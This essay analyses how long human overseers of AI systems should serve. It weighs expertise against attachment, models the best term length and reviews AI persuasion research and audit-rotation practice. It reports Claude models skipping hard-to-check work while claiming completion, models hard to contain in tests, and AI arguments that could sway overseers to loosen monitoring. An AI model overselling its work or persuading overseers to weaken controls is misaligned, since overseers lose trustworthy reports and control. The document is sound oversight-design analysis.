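Part of that sense is knowing how the model usually fails. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worked heavily with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and described their habits in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 often skipped the parts hardest to check and then claimed to have finished. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't.

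A reviewer who knows this will ask the question every time. A newcomer may accept the model's long list of finished work. Asking a second AI system to check may not help. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if he hadn't told them what kind to look for.

He was giving the models unusually hard work, and he expects people who use them for ordinary programming to see fewer of these problems. So two overseers with a year's experience each may know different things about the same model, depending on what they have asked it to do.

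An experienced overseer also learns how a model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in use. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish about their research at Anthropic, discusses a test in which Claude was managing an inbox full of emails about flagrant wrongdoing. Claude gathered the evidence and sent it to an investigative reporter at a plainly made-up address. Bowman, who works on alignment, took this as a sign that the model was playing along with a story, because it knows such an address wouldn't reach anyone. He thinks transcripts like this are informative but predict real behaviour less well than people might expect.

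That judgement would be hard to turn into a rule. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks suspicious, and software could search for such remarks, but Bowman doesn't consider them a strong indicator. He also looks for behaviour that "feels a little cartoonish". A newcomer might take the inbox transcript as proof that Claude would do the same at work. An experienced overseer who has become attached might make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning as role play.

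Other oddities are easier to pass on to a successor. Bowman and Kyle Fish were surprised to find that two copies of Claude, left to talk freely, tend to drift into discussing consciousness, then extravagant gratitude, and finally near silence. Someone who first saw this in a log might spend days investigating it. At first only people who had read the transcripts knew about it, but Anthropic has since published the finding, so a successor can look it up.

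Experience with alarms builds up slowly because serious ones are rare. AINews reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, or roughly 200 a month across the company, and OpenAI's own staff triggered many of those to test the system. None reached the highest level of severity. These figures predate the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, but they suggest that an overseer could serve a long term without handling an alarm of the highest severity.

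Overseers also need to know how their own company would respond to trouble. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work or escape control. The assessment took about six months, and most of the effort went into finding out who would see a given piece of misbehaviour, whom they would tell and how quickly that person would act. This meant talking to hundreds of people. The team also discovered that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they were examining.

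Much of what the team learned is now in a report of about 60 pages, and Bowman expects later assessments to go faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also analysed 6,390 test transcripts and described failures distinctive to particular models. Organisations can therefore write down much of what their overseers know. But a report becomes outdated as the company changes its tools, and a successor who reads it still hasn't met the hundreds of people who contributed to it.

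### Insiders who raise the alarm

Some insiders are very worried about the AI systems they know best, although the usual argument for rotation assumes that overseers become more lenient with time. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills about models that had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

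Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly.

Worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show what share of staff agree with them. It also doesn't include how long these employees had worked with the models. Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But senior staff haven't necessarily worked with one model for long, and they may be more concerned because they hear about more incidents.

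In a post for Redwood Research earlier in 2026, by contrast, Greenblatt wrote that AI company employees were especially likely to believe that current systems were well aligned. Both accounts could be true, since he was mainly discussing models already on sale, and someone can trust those while fearing the next one. His own heavy use of Claude had made him more critical of it, so familiarity doesn't always lead to leniency.

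Rotation would move critics along with everyone else. A critic who moved to another team could still object, but she would have no authority over the model that worried her and would no longer see its transcripts every day. Her successor would need time to discover what had alarmed her. But a fixed term gives critics some protection, because a manager can't end it early to get rid of them.

### A calculation of the best term

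A company choosing a term has to balance growing skill against declining independence. Suppose an overseer has spent t months in a post. Her skill is the chance that she notices a real problem, and her independence is the chance that she reports it once she has noticed. For illustration, let:

- skill = 1 − 0.5e^(−t/4)
- independence = e^(−t/40)

Here e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. Skill starts at 0.5, reaches 0.82 after four months and is close to 1 after a year. Independence starts at 1 and falls to 0.74 after a year and 0.41 after three years.

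The chance that the overseer both notices and reports a problem is the chance that she notices it multiplied by the chance that she reports what she notices. It starts at 0.5 because she is new, peaks at 0.77 after about seven months, and is back to 0.5 after 28 months, when she notices nearly everything but reports only half of it.

To find the average over a whole term of T months, add up the product over the term and divide by T:

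average = (1/T) × [40(1 − e^(−T/40)) − 1.818(1 − e^(−0.275T))]

The 0.275 is 1/4 + 1/40, the combined rate at which the two effects fade, and 1.818 is 0.5 divided by 0.275.

| Length of term | Average chance of catching and reporting a problem |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.62 |
| 6 months | 0.68 |
| 9 months | 0.71 |
| 12 months | 0.72 |
| 18 months | 0.70 |
| 24 months | 0.68 |
| 36 months | 0.61 |

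The best term is about a year. After that, an overseer's chance of catching and reporting a problem falls below her average for the term so far, so each further month lowers the average. The average changes very little near its peak, so terms of nine or eighteen months would do almost as well, but three months or three years would be clearly worse.

Even a well-timed handover makes oversight worse at first. After a year, a newcomer with a 0.5 chance of catching and reporting a problem replaces an overseer with a 0.72 chance. The newcomer needs about two and a half months to become better than the old overseer would have been by then.

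On these numbers, the eighteen-month reviewer's chance is 0.63, and a successor's would exceed it after five or six weeks. If her company moved her now, it would be wise to make the engineers wait at least that long for a decision on loosening the monitoring.

### What happens if the assumptions are wrong?

The best term depends heavily on how fast independence declines, and on whether it declines at all.

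| Assumption | Best term | Average at best term | Average for 12 months | Average for 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | About 12 months | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Skill takes three times as long to build (12 in place of 4) | About 15 months | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Independence falls four times as fast (10 in place of 40) | Under 4 months | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Half of overseers never lose independence | About 20 months | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
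| No overseer loses independence | No limit | Approaches 1 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

If overseers learn more slowly, oversight is much worse, but the best term length is only three months longer. A longer term gives an overseer more time to use her skill, but her independence keeps falling throughout it.

If half of the overseers stay as independent as on their first day, as the worried insiders might, the best term length rises to about 20 months, and three-year terms do as well as one-year terms. If nobody loses independence, rotation loses expertise without any benefit, and if long contact makes overseers more willing to report problems, it does more harm.

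Research on other professions doesn't settle which row is closest to the truth. FDA investigators report fewer findings by a second visit, which suggests short terms, but American audit partners show no clear decline over their five years, which suggests long ones.

The calculation also leaves out the effect of expecting a successor. The Argentine loan officers reported more bad news as a handover approached, so an overseer's independence might recover towards the end of a fixed term. That would favour setting a definite end date, however long the term.

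### Overlapping handovers

A company can lose less expertise in a handover by having the new overseer first work alongside the old one. Suppose the newcomer spends two months learning before taking over, and so starts with a skill of 0.70 instead of 0.50. If her independence is still intact, the average for a twelve-month term rises from 0.72 to 0.78.

However, the newcomer may pick up her predecessor's habits and friendships during those two months, as an audit partner might while shadowing. If her independence starts to decline on the first day of the overlap, the average rises only to 0.74. The company could keep more of the benefit by having her judge a set of old cases alone before she hears how her predecessor decided them.

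Overlap also shortens the best term to about eight months in both versions, because each change of overseer does less harm. But the company has to pay two people for two months of every term, which adds a quarter to the staff cost of eight-month terms and a sixth to that of twelve-month terms. It also needs the second person to be available, which is difficult when so few people can do the work.

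### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published measurements of these quantities for people who oversee AI systems:

- how many real problems a new overseer misses, compared with an experienced one
- how many months it takes to close that gap, and how much a good handover shortens it
- whether overseers become less willing to report problems over time, and how quickly
- how much of what they know about one model applies to the next

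Skill would be the easiest to measure. OpenAI's staff already set off alarms on purpose, so a company could plant known problems among the real alarms and compare how often new and experienced overseers catch them. This test would measure independence less well, because an overseer loses nothing by reporting a planted problem, while reporting a real one may embarrass a colleague, delay a release or show that she was wrong last month.

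The calculation also gives every problem equal weight. An overseer who catches 72% of problems but misses the one dangerous escape attempt has done worse than one who catches half of them, including that one. Overseers get no practice on the rarest problems, so a company could misjudge its most serious risk even if it used measured averages.

### How long does a model stay in service?

An overseer's knowledge of a model is worth much less once the company has retired it. Leading models last about as long as the terms in the calculation. In Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company says it has deprecated most of its models, meaning that it has announced their retirement, around a year after release. The retirement schedules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for developers give these approximate lifetimes, counted from the date in each model's full name:

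| Model | Months in service |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 16 |
| o3 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 22 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 29 |

A model usually remains the most capable one available for only weeks or months. GPT-4 led an index of model performance for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a median lead of about seven weeks. That figure covers all developers, so one company's best model changes less often. Even so, an overseer on a twelve-month term could see her company's most powerful system replaced before she leaves.

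Some of an overseer's knowledge of one model would carry over to the next. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 stop early and oversell its work much as Opus 4.5 had, but less severely and usually later in a long task. He thought there was about a 70% chance that such problems would be greatly reduced within a year. An overseer who still relied on his description of Opus 4.5 might soon be looking for the wrong problems.

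Changing models can therefore reduce her skill. It may not restore her independence, because many of her ties are not to the model itself, and she may like the new model too if it has a similar personality.

With the original numbers, an overseer who stays for a second year averages 0.63 in that year if all her skill carries over to the new model and 0.53 if none of it does. A newcomer would average 0.72 either way, so the argument for replacing the overseer is strongest when the model changes.

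Changing overseers on release day would be a mistake, though, because the company would have its least experienced people in place just when many more customers were starting to use the model. The new overseer would need to start months earlier, during internal testing. The models that worry Mills's sources are all at that stage, which the lifetimes in the table don't include.

Some work also needs people to stay until it is finished. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published a sabotage assessment of the model that autumn. A strict six-month term could have removed people from the assessment just as they were finishing it. A company could extend a term until the current report is complete, as long as it sets a firm final date.

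The eighteen-month reviewer's model has already lasted longer than four of the seven in the table. If a replacement is due soon, her company could keep her on the old model until it is retired and assign someone else to the new one, since any reviewer would have a lot to learn about the new one.

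## Does rotation help when the AI can talk to every replacement?

Rotation probably helps less when staff oversee an AI system than when they oversee a bank or a factory. It relies on influence building up slowly within one relationship, so that a newcomer starts out nearly free of that influence. But in a recent experiment, a single conversation with a chatbot changed people's opinions far more than eight weeks of covert argument did. A new overseer may also hear the same arguments from the same system as her predecessor did, and may even learn the job from it.

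### Eight weeks or one conversation

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared slow persuasion with fast by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

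Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

If overseers respond in the same way, a term limit deals with the smaller danger, because the conversation that persuades a reviewer can happen in her first week. The earlier calculation of the best term length assumed that a newcomer starts fully independent. If early persuasion lowers everyone's independence by the same proportion, oversight is worse at every term length, but the best length stays the same.

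The experiment doesn't show that slow influence is always weak. An economic policy may seldom come up in eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, whereas a reviewer discusses her model's behaviour every working day. The chatbot was also arguing for a position, which is different from gaining a reviewer's affection. Rotation could still help against fondness that takes months to develop.

### AI against debate champions

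*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI system.

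The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

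The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

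Because the effect fades, a conversation the day before a decision should influence an overseer much more than one she had last winter. A company worried about this influence would do better to control who argues with her before a decision than to limit her years in the post. But long tenure would matter if repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether they do.

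### Are overseers as easy to persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues mention AI auditors as possible targets of persuasion by a system with harmful aims, but they didn't test any. They measured political opinions and small donations, which are imperfect substitutes for decisions about controls.

People lose nothing by changing a political opinion, and often no fact would prove them wrong. The question of whether an alarm was false usually has a correct answer, and an overseer can check the records before she decides. Giving away a few pence is also a much smaller step than removing a safeguard. Even if an overseer's opinion does change, her actions may not. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both opinions and actions, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI's effects on the two can be unrelated.

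The researchers in these experiments also told the AI systems to persuade people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models changed people's views when told to argue for a side, but had no meaningful effect when they only gave information. A model that answers an overseer's routine questions may therefore do little to change her mind. But an engineer tired of waiting for alarms could ask the model to write the strongest case for loosening the monitoring. The overseer would then face a persuasive argument even if the model had no aim of its own.

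Overseers know they are dealing with an AI system, and doubting it is part of their job, which may protect them somewhat. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, and people who read the warning argued back more. Knowing only that a message comes from an AI system seems to help less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference.

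Overseers are more exposed to AI persuasion than voters in one respect, because their employer pays them to read what the system writes and they can't ignore it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion has had little visible effect on elections because people don't have to listen. When one campaign sent chatbot messages to voters, only 1.7% replied. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also lists getting people's attention as one of several obstacles, but thinks it is even harder to change a view someone already holds.

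An overseer might also loosen a control without becoming convinced that the model is safe. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their existing views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident. An overseer who suspects that something is wrong may need to become only slightly less confident to dismiss an alarm.

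The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to decisions about controls. But an AI system can probably influence an overseer after only brief contact, and rotation can't prevent that.

### When both overseers hear the same explanation

Rotation gives a company a second opinion, which is worth most when the two overseers make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a bad case for looser monitoring. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. More generally, the chance is:

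p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each overseer's chance of a mistake, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the chance that both accept the bad case rises to 12%. If ρ is 1, the chance is 20%, and the second overseer adds nothing. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the correlation for people who oversee the same AI system.

The chance that a replacement repeats her predecessor's mistakes is probably well above zero, because automated monitoring chooses much of what each overseer sees. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A new reviewer would get the same 50. If she asked the model to explain one of them, she might well get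 the explanation that satisfied her predecessor.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) discusses a similar problem among the public, which it calls "manufactured consensus". A chatbot with a single persona talks to many people and can shift their opinions without their noticing. The paper suggests that varying the persona might help, though there is little research on this. An overseer could ask another company's model to interpret a transcript, which might make her mistakes less like her predecessor's.

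When successive overseers tend to make the same judgements, rotation also does less to encourage honest reporting before anyone leaves. The Argentine loan officers reported bad news because a successor was likely to expose it. An overseer who expects her successor to accept the same explanation she did has much less reason to admit her doubts.

### Is there anyone unattached to take over?

Almost everyone at Anthropic who could replace an attached overseer probably works with Claude already. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research AI does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. According to Ifeng, that share was under 1% in February, and Claude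 at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, though it does none of it entirely alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an earlier figure for programming.

Anthropic even relied on Claude to produce the estimate. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude investigated how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then graded how automated each kind of task was.

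People can use a model every day without becoming attached to it. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Many described checking Claude's output. The survey wasn't anonymous, and staff who were keen on Claude may have been more likely to answer.

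Relying on a model gives a person a professional stake in its controls. An engineer who does most of her work with Claude loses time whenever monitoring holds it back, so she has a reason to want looser limits even if she doesn't like Claude much. A company can find a replacement who is less attached than the person leaving, but it may not find one with no tie to the model at all.

Moving an overseer to a different model may not weaken her attachment either. Anthropic's models share the name Claude, and one engineer in the survey expected colleagues to spend their time "talking to a lot of Claudes". Someone who likes Claude may be inclined to like the next version before she has used it. If her term restarts with each new model, she could spend ten years with what feels like the same colleague. But affection doesn't always carry over, since many users who campaigned for GPT-4o disliked its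 replacement.

### Learning the job from the model

Anthropic's survey and follow-up interviews also found that staff now ask Claude many of the questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee put the share at 80–90%. Several said Claude could coach junior staff, and a senior engineer was sad that juniors came to them less often, though the juniors were learning faster. About half of those interviewed said their team worked together as before.

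A new overseer has many questions, and her predecessor has moved on to other work, so she may ask the model what a particular alarm usually means. Her sense of what is normal will then come partly from the system she is supposed to check. The answer may be correct, but she has little experience to test it against. A security engineer told Anthropic's interviewers about a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem that took experience to recognise.

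Rotation could therefore increase a system's influence, because it keeps replacing people who can contradict the system with people who can't yet. Hackenburg and colleagues' results offer some support for this. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is small, but a new overseer who hears one thing from her predecessor and another from the model may be in a similar position to the people who knew less.

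Some of Anthropic's engineers do certain tasks without Claude to keep their skills. A new overseer could likewise spend her first weeks learning only from records and colleagues, though her predecessor would need to be available for much of that time.

### Persuaded or captured?

The hardest case for any rule on attachment is an overseer who changes her mind because the system is right. Suppose a system tells two reviewers that most of its alarms come from a harmless nightly backup. One checks the backup records and finds that the explanation is true, while the other has come to trust the system and doesn't look. Both recommend loosening the monitoring, and both sincerely say that the argument convinced them.

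They differ in whether they would have noticed if the claim had been false. A reviewer can't tell this from how convincing the argument felt. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI system that argued either for it or against it. The researchers allowed the system to lie and found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the system as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

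Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is useful, but it concerns only what the system does. An honest system can still be mistaken, and an overseer can accept a good reason without inspecting it.

If the company removes both reviewers, it prevents a careless approval but also loses a correct discovery about its own monitoring. Such losses could be common, because AI systems are often right. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choices held up against the researcher's 64% of the time by April 2026, up from 51% the previous November. At that rate, the model's arguments are worth checking but far from reliable enough to accept unchecked.

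A rule that removed every overseer whose mind the system had changed would also leave oversight to careful people who hadn't yet heard a good argument and stubborn people whom no argument would move. Neither group would be likely to remove a control that had stopped being useful.

### Can other people judge the argument in writing?

A sound argument should hold up in writing, so the company could ask the reviewer to write out her case, then give it to people who have never discussed it with the system. This could preserve what she learned even if she took no part in the decision.

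Replacing conversation with a written document removes some of AI's persuasive advantage. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same models. A document also gives a panel time to check claims one at a time. The AI systems that debated at full speed made about 37 factual claims per conversation, far more than anyone could verify in 14 minutes. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI system's arguments for a conspiracy theory.

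But the same figures imply that a written message has about two-thirds of the persuasive effect of a conversation. Argyle (2025) found even less difference between a conversation and a single generic message. The written messages in the experiment Hedrih describes moved people's views by almost 10 points. A bad written argument could still persuade people who have never talked with the system.

It also matters who writes the reviewer's case. If she drafts it with the model's help, the panel may read the model's argument instead of hers. Writing it herself might make her more careful. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. AI arguments against a conspiracy theory improved the posts considerably, while arguments for one had little effect. Apparently some people who had moved towards a false belief didn't pass it on, though their posts had no real consequences.

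Even a document with only true statements can mislead by leaving something out, as a researcher warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The company has just excluded the experienced overseer, who is the person most likely to notice the omission. She may also have good reasons she can't fully put into words, such as a feel for which alarms are false. A panel from outside the company would be more independent but might see less of the evidence, as readers of METR's redacted assessment did.

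The panel can avoid some of these problems by testing the argument as well as reading it. If the reviewer says that most alarms come from a nightly backup, someone can pick 200 alarms at random and trace each one without reading the model's explanation. The result doesn't depend on how careful the reviewer was or whether she was fond of the model.

This works for claims about things that happen often. But the panel can't use past alarms to settle a claim that the model would never misuse wider access, because the model hasn't had that access yet. The panel may then have little to go on except the argument itself, and its persuasiveness is very weak evidence that it is true.

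## What would a workable rule look like?

A workable rule would probably stop the people most closely tied to an AI system from loosening the controls on it, while still letting them give evidence about it. Someone else would recheck a random sample of their past decisions. Of these measures, rechecking has the best evidence. In an Indian experiment, pollution auditors reported far more truthfully under a reform that included surprise rechecks, although the researchers did not test the rechecks separately from the rest of the reform.

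A company could combine several of these designs:

| Design | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms with an overlapping handover | Ties that grow over years | Some expertise, and double staffing during handovers | Shares, and persuasion that works within days |
| Recusal from single decisions | A known tie affecting one decision | Little, if a qualified colleague is free | Ties that nobody declares |
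| Different people to work with the system and to decide on its controls | Daily contact affecting the final decision | Deciders who know the system less well | Slanted reports to the deciders |
| Random assignment with rechecks | Shopping for a lenient overseer, and hiding doubts | Doing some of the work twice | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
| A one-way rule: attached staff may tighten controls but not loosen them | Attached staff loosening controls | Slower removal of useless controls | Failing to tighten |

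### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes work with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain factories with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm, which measured the factory's air and water pollution in three visits and reported to the regulator.

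On paper the system had strong safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's certificate for false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers put a randomly chosen half of them under new rules:

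- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

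The colleges also visited some plants under the old rules, which showed how unreliable the ordinary audits were. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in ordinary audits falsely showed that a plant was complying.

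The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These 15 firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

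Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a bundle, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the scheme got it at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after a surprise visit from the colleges, which is tentative evidence that rechecks work by themselves. The researchers think each part depends on the others. With rechecks alone, for instance, plants could still look for an auditor known to be lenient.

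J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat changed its audit rules in 2015, when the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and a second check on their work.

### What an AI company could borrow from Gujarat

Gujarat's old rules suggest that it is risky to rely on term limits. Changing the auditor every three years did not produce honest reports while the plant still chose and paid the next one. However, these auditors had a financial tie to the plant, and many apparently knew their reports were false. The experiment didn't test whether the reform it tested would help someone who likes the party she oversees and sincerely misjudges it.

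If the company drew reviewers at random from a qualified pool, engineers who want looser monitoring couldn't choose who rules on it. Drawing a new overseer for every task would waste a lot of knowledge, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A company could therefore draw lots for each term in a post, and separately for each major decision.

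A recheck works only if it doesn't depend on the first answer. The colleges went back to the same chimneys and measured the smoke themselves. At an AI company, the rechecker could trace a flagged action through the computer records before seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the model's explanation. The colleges were also barred from auditing these plants, so they weren't competing for the auditors' work. A rechecker is less independent if he hopes to get the reviewer's job or expects the reviewer to recheck his own decisions next month.

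Rechecks suit overseers who make many small decisions. If someone rechecks a fifth of a reviewer's decisions at random and she has private doubts about only one, the recheck will probably miss it. If she has doubts about n of them, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five decisions and 89% for ten. Large decisions, such as approving a release, need a second look every time.

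The choice of cases should be random, too. European law requires surprise audits of medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would limit them to cases where safety data raise a concern or an authority requests one. That would save money, but an inspector who visits only where there are already signs of trouble will find few unsuspected problems. An AI company that rechecked only disputed alarms would have the same difficulty.

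### Term limits in technology law

The European Union already limits how long some auditors of technology companies can serve. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, rules out an organisation that has done these audits for the same company for "longer than 10 consecutive years". It also bans fees that depend on the result.

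The ten-year limit applies to the organisation, so one person could lead a platform's audit for the whole decade. No auditor can reach the limit before the 2030s, and there is no evidence yet of whether it works.

The rule for medical devices deals with individuals and is much stricter. A manufacturer hires a notified body, an organisation that a European government has authorised to certify devices. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the notified body's lead auditor may normally "neither lead nor attend" the same manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row. The other members of the team must rotate "at appropriate intervals", which the regulation doesn't define. The European Commission's 2025 proposal would not change the three-year limit.

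Some rules limit consecutive audits instead of years in the post. Under the *Two consecutive audit rule* of Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR), an auditor who has checked the same part of an operator's business, such as maintenance, twice in a row must leave the next check to someone else. An AI company could similarly bar anyone from approving looser controls on the same system more than twice in a row. This would fit the evidence that inspectors' findings become less informative on repeat visits, and it would not require rotating out an overseer who had spent two years in the post without making such a decision.

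Terms should end at different times, so that a whole team doesn't leave at once, as the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank did. In Britain, according to ICAEW's *rotation of audit partners and staff*, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit can serve five years, while the partner who reviews the work's quality can serve seven. Under an older ethical standard from the FRC, the country's audit regulator, firms should consider the team's experience and continuity when planning rotations, and have successors ready.

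An AI company with four overseers on twelve-month terms could replace one every three months. At each handover, the three who stayed would have served about three, six and nine months, and the newcomer could learn from all of them. The main risk is that the newcomer also learns to ignore the same things they do.

### Losing a vote without losing a voice

A recusal rule can bar an overseer from making a decision, alone or with others, but still let her advise the people who make it. If it also bars her from advising, they lose access to what she knows. American officials with a financial interest in a matter may neither decide it nor advise on it. That is sensible when many other people could give the same advice, but an AI company may have only two or three people who understand a particular monitor.

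The European limit on lead auditors of medical devices also takes away more than a vote. The former lead can't attend the audit, so she can't point out what the new team is missing, though her successor can still read her reports. PJR, a certification company, takes a softer approach to audits of electronics recyclers in its *R2v3 Code of Practices* (2024). If one person has led all the audits for the previous three years, PJR requires a new lead auditor for the recertification audit. But the old lead may join the new one's team, and can take charge again at the next routine audit.

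PJR's rule keeps nearly all of the old auditor's knowledge, but it may not provide much of a fresh look, because the newcomer leads only one audit, alongside the person whose work she is reviewing, and then hands the job back. An AI company could do better by controlling when the recused expert speaks. The new decision-maker would examine the raw records and write down a provisional view, then hear the expert's evidence and question her about it. If the decision-maker's view changed, anyone reading the file could see what had changed it.

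Courts make the same distinction. An American federal judge who has personal knowledge of the disputed facts must leave the case, but the same knowledge makes someone useful as a witness. Unlike a colleague giving informal advice, a witness also has to answer questions from people who doubt her.

A company could make the separation permanent, so that nobody who works closely with a system decides on its controls. The European Union requires this for medical devices. Assessors examine the device and sign a recommendation, but different people at the notified body must make the final decision. Nobody has to accuse an assessor of bias, because the rule applies to all of them. The assessors must also document their work well enough to convince people who weren't involved, and later reviewers can check that record.

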